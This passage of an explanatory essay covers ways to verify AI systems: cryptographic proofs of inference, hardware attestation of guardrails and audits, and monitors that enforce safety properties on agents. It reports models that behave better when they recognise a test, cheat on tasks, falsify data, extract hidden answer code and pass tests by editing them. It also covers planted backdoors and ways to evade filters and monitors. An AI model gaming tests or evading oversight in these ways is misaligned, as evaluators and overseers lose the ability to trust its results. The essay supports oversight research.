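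Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to generate a proof for 4,096 tokens processed by Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model. Generating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token.

FlashProve works on a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. This figure is not directly comparable with Sable's because the baselines differ. According to Song, FlashProve's overhead is measured against the time a fast eight-GPU server needs to read the prompt, whereas Solberg compares Sable with its own whole-number version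 of the model.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports the first system to prove, from start to finish, that a model produced every token of a reply, though for smaller models.

| System | Model | Reported speed | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per inference | The layers' computation for one inference |
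| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute | Every token of the reply |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | The whole reply, including random draws and stopping |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 | By default, one token |

FlashProve's default proof runs the model over up to 1,024 tokens of text and shows that the single token that follows is the model's top choice. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard.

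Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the weights. A customer could reconstruct the entire model from about 19,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public. Each proof is about 135 MB and takes 19 seconds to check, which suits an auditor better than someone chatting on a phone. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are about 18.8 MB.

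Anthropic's team proved in Lean that FlashProve's protocol hides the weights and is sound, meaning that a cheating prover has almost no chance of success. Song notes that the hiding proofs cover single requests but not yet batches. The team tested the C++ and GPU code that implements the protocol but did not verify it, so FlashProve could have bugs like those at the boundaries of the verified code in IronFleet and Verdi. Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, has a similar gap because its 28 Lean modules do not connect the program that builds the equations to the abstract equations in the theorems.

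### A different model from the one people know

The whole-number function F creates another specification gap. Solberg ran Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original floating-point version on the same Wikipedia text and found that their top choices for the next token differed at 13.7% of positions. A single different token can change everything that follows it, so the two versions will often give different replies to the same prompt. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick is somewhat closer to its 16-bit original, differing at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

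A converted model can produce different tokens without giving worse answers. Solberg also converted two newer Qwen models, and both scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a set of school mathematics problems and a broad knowledge test. But one of them began 527 of its 1,319 answers to the mathematics problems in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. Rounding alone caused this unintended change.

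The gap matters if the provider promises Qwen2.5-32B as its makers released it, because the proof covers a closely related whole-number version instead. The provider can avoid the problem by serving the whole-number version and saying so. Solberg wrote software that runs this version about as fast as an ordinary 8-bit version for one user, and at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed for 32 users at once. Safety testers would then have to test the whole-number version, because results for the original may not apply to it.

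Song instead proves statements about the floating-point computation that the provider actually ran. The proof checks randomly chosen pieces of that computation and accepts small rounding differences. This removes the need for a substitute model but gives a weaker guarantee. By default, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. If at least half is bad, each random check has at least an even chance of hitting a bad piece, so 105 checks all miss with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider who tries 2⁶⁴ times then has at most about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of ever passing.

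These defaults are sensible against a provider who wants to save money, because replacing a few tokens saves almost nothing. They are less suitable for someone worried about what a model might do, because a harmful instruction, or a line of code that opens a security hole, may be only a dozen tokens long. Song says the system does not protect against small changes to the output. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 requires more checks, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much work. The proofs are already slow. Proving a reply that a 0.6-billion-parameter model generated in 5.5 seconds takes about 570 seconds, so Song suggests proving about 1% of replies, chosen at random.

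Other researchers have further reduced the proving work by checking only part of the computation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, proved 5 of the 163 blocks of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 computation, and Song reports that this took 1,259 seconds. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduce the prover's work to milliseconds. The provider commits to all the intermediate values, and the verifier follows a random path from the output back to the input, checking each value on the path against the committed weights. Their security argument covers substitute models that behave very differently from the promised one, so it would be risky to rely on it against a model retrained to misbehave only on one rare topic.

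### Why a valid proof says nothing about alignment

If a provider uses Sable without any shortcuts and the proof is valid, a customer can be practically certain that y = F(W, x, r). But the equations hold for any weights, including those of a model that lies whenever it expects to get away with it. An honest prover can therefore produce a valid proof for misaligned weights with the same amount of computation as for aligned ones.

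Bayes' rule makes the consequence exact. Let M mean that the model is misaligned, A that it is aligned, and V that the proof is valid. Then:

> P(M | V) = P(V | M) × P(M) / [P(V | M) × P(M) + P(V | A) × P(A)]

Suppose the customer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is misaligned. Aligned and misaligned weights are equally likely to yield a valid proof, so P(V | M) and P(V | A) are the same number, v. After a valid proof, the customer's estimate becomes 0.1v / (0.1v + 0.9v), which is still 10%. Better cryptography can't change this result, because v cancels out.

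A provider's willingness to supply proofs might be some evidence about the provider, since careful providers may offer them more readily than careless ones. In that case, P(V | M) would be slightly lower than P(V | A). But this evidence comes from the provider's choice, so it would disappear if a law required all providers to supply proofs.

A customer might also take a valid proof to mean that a large model did a large amount of work, if the provider keeps the weights secret and publishes only the model's size. Song cites the Hollow-LLM attack of Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in which a provider fills a nominally large model with zeros or other trivial weights. The proofs are valid, but the model does much less work than its size suggests.

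### Tying the deployed model to a tested one

People don't have to judge a model from the proof alone. They can test the model first, and the cryptographic commitment then ties the tested model to the deployed one. Anchuri and colleagues describe using this to show that a "certified" system is producing the answers. They also mention *fairwashing*, in which a company shows auditors an unbiased model but gives its customers a biased one. Sanjaya and colleagues similarly argue that a formal proof that one model is fair doesn't help a customer who receives answers from another.

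Suppose, again for illustration, that a safety test catches 80% of misaligned models and wrongly fails 10% of aligned ones. Misaligned models therefore pass 20% of the time and aligned ones 90% of the time. For a model that passes, the 10% estimate changes as follows:

> P(M | pass) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 2.4%

All of this improvement comes from the test, but the 2.4% applies to the model that was tested, and customers use whatever model the provider deploys. If they think there is a 20% chance that the provider has swapped in another model, and that half of such substitutes are misaligned, their estimate for the deployed model is 0.8 × 2.4% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 12%, which is higher than before the test. With a commitment to the tested weights and a valid proof for each reply, the chance of an unnoticed swap is close to zero, so the 2.4% also applies to the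 deployed model.

This seems to me too strong a benefit to dismiss as mere bookkeeping, but it comes with conditions.

The benefit depends on what the commitment covers. The tester must have run the weights behind c with the same F, because rounding alone can change a model's answers. Instructions that the provider adds to the prompt also affect the model's behaviour. Solberg requires the customer to receive the full prompt, including these instructions, while Song's system keeps them secret but commits to them. Retraining the model produces new weights and a new commitment, so the old test result no longer applies.

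The test's 80% detection rate matters most, and cryptography cannot establish it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is among the 20% that the test misses, and the commitment then links the deployed model to that mistaken verdict.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Some hidden flaws could evade every practical test. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a classifier can plant a *backdoor*, a secret way to change its answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Their theorem has two parts, both of which rest on standard kinds of cryptographic assumption:

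- For any model, there is a backdoored version that no efficient tester can tell apart from the original by asking questions. The tester can't find even one input on which the two give different answers.
- For certain simple networks, no efficient tester can detect the backdoor even with all the weights and the training data.

A model with such a backdoor passes any efficient question-and-answer test almost exactly as often as the same model without it. By Bayes' rule, if 10% of the models tested have such a backdoor, about 10% of those that pass will have one too. A commitment to the weights would only ensure that they stay the same, including any backdoor.

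The theorem limits what anyone can learn by inspecting weights, but its result for full access to the weights covers only networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model. The theorem also concerns only backdoors that a trainer plants on purpose. It is not evidence that misaligned aims produced by ordinary training are equally hard to find, and testers may well do better against flaws that nobody designed to be hidden.

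### Agents and their tools

An agent's conduct also depends on what its tools return, such as web pages or the output of programs, and a provider that runs the tools could invent these results. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to cover tool results. It adds a proof that data from a website came over an encrypted connection to that site and a proof that a program ran correctly, then joins these to the proof of the model's computation.

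Wang and colleagues also avoid proving each token separately. A language model's calculation for one token doesn't depend on later tokens, so once the transcript exists, a single pass through the model can check every step. For a 512-token transcript from GPT-2, proving takes 0.40 seconds per token. Proving a real coding assistant's session took about 100 seconds, and checking that proof took 0.28 seconds.

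Such a proof would settle some disputes. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer could learn whether the model did so after reading a real message or one the provider made up. But the proof shows only that the agent received a given web page, which may still contain false information or instructions that an attacker planted. Proving that the agent's action complied with a written policy requires a separate certificate.

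### Proofs of training

The commitment fixes the weights W but does not show where they came from. A proof of training would prove a statement such as W = Train(W₀, D, r), where W₀ is the starting weights, D the training data and r the random numbers used during training. The developer could commit to D without publishing it and then prove, for example, that every document in it had passed a particular filter.

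Anchuri and colleagues observe that developers can tolerate slower proofs for training than for inference, because training happens rarely. Cost is a bigger obstacle. If proving a training run cost 40 times as much as the run itself, the proof for a $100 million model would cost $4 billion. Developers would probably accept an overhead of a few percent. Existing systems mostly prove inference or light fine-tuning, and they use whole-number substitutes for the arithmetic that developers use. These substitutes are a greater problem in training, because each step starts from the previous step's result, so small rounding differences can accumulate into different weights.

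Interest in such proofs comes partly from proposals to slow AI development. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, says on its page for the *AViD Workshop 2026* that companies and countries are reluctant to slow down while rivals race ahead. They may therefore want credible evidence from each other that high-risk development has been limited. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with such limits. These proofs would have to be combined with other evidence, since a valid proof that one model answered a million prompts does not rule out a secret training run on other chips. Song's proof shows only that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, and does not identify the chips used.

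A proof of training could also rule out some backdoors by showing that the developer followed a published procedure and did not edit the weights afterwards. It would have to cover the random numbers used in training too, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can plant a backdoor in some networks by tampering with those numbers alone. Even a flawless proof would not establish what the model's aims are. If the published procedure rewards an agent for passing software tests, the proof confirms that training applied that reward as written, including when the agent passed by editing the tests.

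## Safety filters and safety tests attested by secure hardware

Secure hardware can supply similar evidence with far less computation than cryptographic proofs require, if people trust its manufacturer. This could make it practical for developers to certify more than a model's arithmetic, including the filter that screens an agent's replies and the safety test run on a model before release.

### A filter that provably ran

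Many developers run AI agents as bots on messaging services. A developer may advertise a safety filter, or *guardrail*, but users see only the bot's replies and can't tell whether the filter ran. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that lets a developer prove that the filter ran without revealing how the agent works. They tried it with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. An *enclave* is a protected part of a computer that other software on the machine cannot read or alter.

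1. The developer loads a public program f into the enclave. It contains the filter, and everything that goes into or out of the agent passes through it. The platform computes a hash m of f, called its *measurement*.
2. The developer then loads the private agent. Because the platform has already measured f, m reveals nothing about the agent.
3. A user sends an instruction x, and the agent produces a reply r under the filter's supervision.
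4. The program f computes d = Hash(x, r), and the platform signs a document containing m and d.
5. The user checks Amazon's signature, compares m with the hash of the published program, and compares d with the hash of the instruction and reply on the screen.

The platform measures f itself but signs whatever d it receives. The user can still rely on d because m identifies the published code, which computes d from the real instruction and reply.

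Jin and colleagues then tampered with the system by changing a line of the filter's code in ten trials, a random byte of the signed document in a hundred, and the reply in another hundred. Verification caught every change. This mainly confirms that they implemented the scheme correctly, since any such change should alter a hash or invalidate the signature. Running in the enclave made the filters and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation took another tenth of a second. The enclave also needed a larger machine, which cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent.

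The best argument for accepting this overhead is that developers have good reasons to skip a filter. One filter in the experiments was Loki, a fact checker that searches the web. Even without an enclave, it took about 16 seconds per reply, eight times as long as the agent took to write one. A developer who dropped it would have a faster and cheaper bot, and users wouldn't know. If users insist on attestations, the developer can't skip the declared filter, swap it for a laxer one or quietly weaken it in an update.

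### What the filter lets through

The other filter was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On conversations from ToxicChat, a public dataset, it caught 54% of the unsafe items, so the other 46% would pass with a valid attestation. Loki caught 81% of false answers but also rejected 39% of true ones.

Without Llama Guard, all 1,000 items would get past this stage, so evidence that it ran is useful. But Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should interpret or advertise proof that a filter ran as proof of safety. A dishonest developer can get more harmful replies past the filter than the 54% suggests. Users need the filter's source code to check m, so the developer also has it and can practise evading the filter. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid proof for every message.

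The attestation also covers less of the filter than its name implies. In the experiments, Llama Guard ran outside the enclave, and f reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to AI models. The measurement covers the code that makes the request but not the weights of the model that answers it, so the user has to trust outside companies to run the right model. The agent runs inside the enclave but is not measured, and it might bypass the filter if it could run commands there. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the part the developer keeps private to prompts and other material that cannot execute.

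Someone could write a rule for the agent's private files that is precise enough to enforce, but proving that no unsafe reply gets past the filter would require a definition of "unsafe" that a proof checker could apply. ToxicChat provides only labelled examples. Jin and colleagues propose leaving the choice of filter to a community, which would decide what counts as good practice from research, shared benchmarks and attempts to break the filters. Most users would then rely on the community's judgement. This is close to the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought mathematicians depend on, and it seems a reasonable way to choose a filter, although it would also tell attackers which filter to practise on.

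### Signing a test result

A safety test suffers even more from publicity, because a developer who knows the questions can train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a way to keep the questions secret from the developer and the weights secret from the auditor. The enclave creates an encryption key and attests that the key is its own. The developer uses it to send the model, and the auditor uses it to send the test code and questions. The enclave runs the test, releases a single overall result and signs this statement for a public log:

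> The model with hash h₁, tested by the code with hash h₂ on the data with hash h₃, obtained the result R.

When a customer later uses the model, an enclave checks the model's hash against the log and signs the customer's prompt, the reply and R together. This ties the deployed model to the tested one, as a cryptographic commitment would. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court to show which model was driving and that it had been audited. The check would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

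Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow because Nitro Enclaves cannot use GPUs. A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters produced 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave and 202 on a GPU. Llama Guard is the same size, so moving it into Jin and colleagues' enclave would make a chatbot too slow to use at the prototype's speed. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU, which made the enclave about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves that can use GPUs to bring the overhead down to as little as five times.

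Limited memory also forced them to round the weights to 4 bits. The rounded model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while a 16-bit version on a GPU scored 58.9%. Their design lets a provider attest that a rounded model came from the full one, audit the rounded model and deploy the full one. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because the attestation shows where the rounded model came from but not that the two models behave alike. Solberg's measurements suggest they may often give different replies.

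### Attestation at the speed of a GPU

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, avoid much of this cost by combining an Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU that has its own protected mode and its own attestation. Their system attests a *property*, meaning a stated relationship between an operation's inputs and outputs. For a test, the property is:

> score = Eval(M, T, D)

Here M is the model, T is the tokenizer and D is the test data. The hardware signs hashes of all three and of the score, along with the GPU's attestation and measurements of the software. The system handles training, fine-tuning and chat sessions in the same way, and a verifier can chain the resulting attestations. For example, one might show that a model came from a certain fine-tuning run, and another that this model wrote a certain reply.

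Large datasets need extra care because they stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could alter a record after the system has hashed the file. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record when the program reads it. Training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. Their system multiplies the hashes instead:

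> H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n), modulo a large prime

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the hash of each record dᵢ includes its position i. That way, the owner can't swap two records unnoticed either.

This work took up between 1% and 11% of the total running time for MMLU, depending on the model and on whether the data fitted in protected memory. These figures exclude the overhead of the protected mode itself, because Chantasantitam and colleagues compared runs on machines that were already using it. Attesting a single question is much less efficient. It raised the time for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mostly because the system had to hash the whole model.

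Attesting a training run of almost seven hours added about 24 minutes, or 6%, which is close to what a developer might accept and far less than a cryptographic proof would add. However, the run trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on one GPU. Every leading model needs training across many machines, which Chantasantitam and colleagues leave to future work.

A verifier also needs to know the correct hashes. Chantasantitam and colleagues rely on a *trusted authority* to publish them as reference values. If the authority lists the hash of an easy test, the hardware will sign a high score on that test. Intel and NVIDIA can supply reference values for their own products, but they can't tell a regulator which questions a safe model should pass.

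### The maker of the chip and the holder of the machine

All these certificates require trusting the hardware's maker. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on secure hardware, so anyone with physical access to the machine must be trusted too. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model, including tapping the connection between processor and memory. They proved their protocol secure with Tamarin, the tool used in the Wi-Fi analyses, but the proof also assumes that no such attacks occur. Schnabl and colleagues include physical attackers in their threat model and rely on encrypted memory to stop them.

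The experiments on Nitro Enclaves used Amazon's machines, so a dishonest developer would have had to defeat Amazon's security or get its help. But an AI company with its own data centres would have physical control of the hardware that is supposed to keep it honest.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a forgery harder to pass off, but breaking any one enclave is enough to leak the model's weights or the audit questions. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI models in use, including attestation. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but Ansari considers none adequate when the deployer is a highly capable state. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use attestation to verify an agreement between rival governments.

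### Models that recognise a test

In Schnabl and colleagues' toxicity test, the model gave toxic answers to 12 of 500 prompts (2.4%), so the rate for similar prompts probably lies between about 1.4% and 4.1%. Even if the hardware is sound and every signature is genuine, that estimate assumes that the new prompts come from the same source as the old ones and that the model behaves the same in tests as in other conversations. An agent sorting a company's files gets very different prompts, and recent models often detect that they are being tested.

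Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, an informal experiment by the pseudonymous blogger peralice (2026), shows how much it can change a test result. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that offered an obvious opportunity to do so. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with an extra sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. But an enclave could have signed accurate certificates for both of Fable 5.2's scores, with the same hash for the model and different hashes for the data.

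Developers report the same difficulty in *system cards*, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. Across Apollo's tests, references to being tested appeared in Astra's written reasoning in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when the model reasoned for as long as possible. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Attestation would not have changed that conclusion, because Apollo did not doubt that the figures were genuine.

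OpenAI has some evidence that recognizing tests does not fully explain Astra's better behavior. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra and with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about half as many seriously misaligned actions. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra still took about 57% fewer. This supports the claim that Astra is better behaved than Sol, but the exclusion does not catch cases where a model suspected a test without writing it down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the next system card, notes that GPT-6 Astra was also aware of tests without saying so, and that its successor showed more signs of awareness.

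Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside targets beyond the scope of its task, and it often considered whether the environment was simulated. The results overstate the danger if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, but the institute doesn't yet know whether that is the case.

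A careful tester can withhold results it does not trust. In 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of three tests involving blackmail, murder and a false accusation from its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. An audit that automatically logged its results would have published them with valid signatures. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) offers a partial remedy with a tool that measures how easily models recognise a given test. An auditor could use it to reject the tests that models recognise most easily before certifying anything.

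When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave GPT-5.6 Sol its standard set of software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The final score depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the runs in which the model cheated. A signed hash of the scoring code would at least commit the testers to one rule, so that nobody could change it after seeing the result, but it would not show that the rule was sensible.

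Part of what these scores lack can be stated exactly. Let p₁ be the rate at which a model cheats when its prompt mentions a test, and p₀ the rate when the prompt is otherwise identical but does not. An auditor could require that:

> |p₁ − p₀| ≤ 0.05

An enclave could run the test with both prompts and sign the two estimated cheating rates. On peralice's figures, Fable 5.2 would fail because its rates differ by 0.27, while Fable 5.1 would pass with a difference of 0.04 despite cheating in most runs. The auditor would therefore also need to limit the rates themselves. A model that recognised the test from other clues could still behave well under both prompts and meet both limits.

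To rule that out, an auditor would have to find out how the model represents its situation. Anthropic tries to do this by examining the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The 43% figure also depends on judgement, because another AI model scored the readings from 1 to 10.

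## Limits on an agent's actions that can be stated and proved

In addition to using test scores, developers can restrict what an agent is able to do by making every action pass through a separate program that blocks forbidden ones. This limit applies whether or not the model identifies its situation as a test. For some rules, people can prove that the limit always holds, but they must first state the rule precisely enough for a program to apply it.

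### A monitor that checks each action first

A *monitor* receives every action that an agent proposes and either allows it or stops the agent before the action takes effect. Firewalls and file permissions work this way. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a program that may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It starts in the first state, where it allows everything, and moves to the second when the program reads a file. From then on it allows everything except sending.

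A monitor can enforce a rule only if every action passes through it, the program cannot tamper with it, and it can stop the program. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and that a rule about sending captures what people meant only if "send" covers them all. An AI agent, for example, could send information by emailing it, sharing a document, inviting someone to a meeting or opening a web address that contains the information.

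This check is still needed when the agent's software and hardware have been attested. In *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads*, a draft by a single independent author, Das (2026) points out that an attested agent can still issue a command to delete a company's main database. Das proposes tying each permission to a hash of the exact action, so that permission to transfer 100 dollars to account A could not be used to transfer 100,000 to account B.

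### Safety, liveness and comparisons between runs

Computer scientists have a precise account of which rules a monitor can enforce. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which a run that ends simply repeats its last state. A *trace property* P is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its possible runs belong to the set. Two kinds of trace property matter most. Below, σ is a run, σᵢ is its first i states, α is any finite beginning and β is any continuation:

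> **Safety:** if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β.
>
> **Liveness:** for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. "The agent never deletes the customer database" is a safety property. A liveness property can still be satisfied, whatever has happened so far. "The agent eventually answers every customer" is a liveness property, because however long a customer has waited, an answer could still come. "Safety" is a technical term here, and a safety property need not involve danger.

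Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a trace property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every run except those that are in S but not in P. P is then exactly the set of runs in both S and L. To be a liveness property, L must contain a continuation of every finite beginning of a run. If some beginning had no continuation in L, all its continuations would be in S but not in P. Removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the choice of S.

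They also thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definitions were correct, because "'good things' and 'bad things' are not well-defined concepts." The theory of specifications therefore has a specification gap too, between its formal definitions and the informal ideas they are meant to capture.

Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps, based only on what has happened so far. If it allows a run to continue, the agent might halt at that point, so the run so far must already be acceptable. For example, a monitor can keep an agent from writing to strangers, but it can't make the agent answer customers.

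A monitor that can only stop the agent also cannot enforce some safety properties. "The agent answers every customer within 24 hours" is a safety property because a missed deadline cannot be undone, but stopping the agent would not prevent it from missing the deadline. A monitor that can also add its own actions could send a standard reply in the twenty-third hour. This would satisfy the rule, though the reply might not help the customer.

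Other rules are not trace properties at all. Suppose that no secret may influence what an agent tells outsiders. If it writes "The answer is 7", that run alone does not reveal whether it would have written 7 had the secret been different. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, study rules that apply to a system's whole set of runs. One way to state the rule about secrets is:

> If two runs start in states that look the same to an outsider, the outsider observes the same thing in both.

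Two other such properties are the average response time over all runs and a limit on how much a model's cheating rate may change when its prompt mentions a test.

Removing some of a system's possible runs can break one of these properties, though it can never break a trace property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, with nothing to determine which. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the property holds. If someone removes runs so that the system always outputs the secret bit, the output depends on the secret and the property fails. A monitor works by cutting runs short, so it could create a leak that was not there before, for instance if an outsider could infer the secret from which messages it blocked.

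### An email agent with an approved list

Consider an agent that handles a company's email under the rule that whenever it sends a message, every recipient is on an approved list. Let a₁, a₂, … be the actions that take effect, R(a) the recipients of a message a, and L the list:

> For every i, if aᵢ sends a message, then R(aᵢ) ⊆ L.

The rule that an agent may send messages only to people on a list L is a safety property, because once the agent messages anyone else, no later action can undo the violation. A monitor enforces the rule by comparing the recipients of each proposed message with L and blocking the message if any recipient is not on the list.

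We can prove by induction that the rule always holds. Before the agent has done anything, it has not broken the rule. Suppose it has not broken the rule in its first n actions. The monitor allows the next action only if it is not a message or all its recipients are in L, so the rule also holds after n + 1 actions. It therefore holds for runs of any length.

This proof doesn't refer to the model, so it holds even if the model tries to leak secrets, is controlled by an attacker, or is later retrained. Proofs of inference also work for any weights, but here that is an advantage because the theorem concerns only what the agent does.

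The conclusion depends on the assumptions about the monitor and on a few that are specific to email. The agent must not be able to edit L. The monitor and the mail server must also interpret the address field the same way, or a message with a cleverly written address could pass the check and go somewhere else.

Even if all this holds, the rule may not be what the company wanted. An approved address may belong to a mailing list with 400 members, or to a customer whose account someone has stolen. The rule also doesn't limit what the agent can send to approved recipients. An agent that never sends a message satisfies the rule, just as the program that returned an empty list satisfied the first sorting specification.

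### Rules that need more than a list

Now suppose the company says that no confidential content may leave, even paraphrased. A monitor could search each message for passages from confidential files, and someone could prove that no such passage gets through. But the agent could still translate a passage into French or summarise it, and no one could list every possible paraphrase for the monitor to search for.

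The rule about secrets and outsiders avoids the problem because it does not depend on wording. If outsiders would receive the same messages whatever the confidential files contained, no paraphrase of those files can have reached them. To state the rule exactly, the company has to decide which information is confidential and what outsiders can observe, which may include the timing of messages. The rule would not protect a remark about closing an office in an email that nobody marked as confidential.

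A monitor cannot enforce exactly this rule, because it observes only one run. A tester could run the agent twice with the same random numbers and different secrets. A difference in the messages would prove a leak, but identical messages would not rule out a leak of other secrets. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule that implies the desired one. For the email agent, the stricter rule could be "no messages to outsiders after reading a confidential file". This rule is provable, but it would stop the agent from confirming a lunch appointment with an outsider after reading such a file.

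Even the exact rule is stricter than most companies would want. It would stop an agent from quoting a customer one price from a confidential list, because a secret would have influenced the message, even though the quote is proper. To allow such quotes, the company would have to specify which facts may go to whom and under what conditions. It could do this for prices, but it would struggle to do it for everything a salesperson might reasonably mention.

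Next, suppose every message must serve the user's purpose. For a narrow task, this can reduce to conditions that a program can look up. A refund agent might have to check that the order exists, that the goods have come back and that the refund does not exceed the price paid. For an agent whose instruction is to keep important clients happy, one could write:

> The expected value to the user is higher if the agent sends the message than if it does not.

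This rule requires a model of how clients react to messages and a number for how much the user values each outcome, so it is less precise than it looks. Given both, a monitor could apply the rule, and a proof could show that every message scored well under that model and those numbers, but not that either is accurate.

People may not have settled on a purpose beforehand. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) observes that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless people agree in advance which of these counts, they can call almost any bad result unintended. Großmann accepts that people can specify narrow targets, such as restricting an agent to approved actions, but argues that general guarantees across open-ended use are infeasible. The examples of the refund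 agent and the client-pleasing agent support that distinction.

Finally, the company might require that the agent never mislead anyone. "We have had no complaints about this product" is true if the product went on sale this morning, but it will probably mislead a buyer. To detect this, a monitor would need information about the facts, what the buyer already believes and what the buyer will conclude. To exempt honest mistakes, it would also need evidence of what the agent took to be true, which formal definitions of deception do not supply. The company could prove a much narrower claim, such as that every price in a message matches the price in its database, but the agent could still mislead a buyer by leaving out the delivery charge.

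### Three designs for certified actions

Several designs from 2026 go beyond a simple monitor by producing evidence that outsiders can check. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an agent attach a cryptographic proof to each important action, showing that the action satisfies an agreed policy. The method translates the policy into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false:

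- "x equals y" becomes (x − y)².
- "Both conditions hold" becomes the sum of their values, which is 0 only if both are 0.
- "At least one condition holds" becomes the product, which is 0 if either value is 0.

Suppose the approved recipients are numbers 3 and 8. The rule then requires (r − 3)² × (r − 8)² to equal 0 for a recipient r. Recipient 8 gives 25 × 0 = 0 and passes, while recipient 5 gives 4 × 9 = 36 and fails. A message to both 8 and 5 fails because the sum is 0 + 36 = 36.

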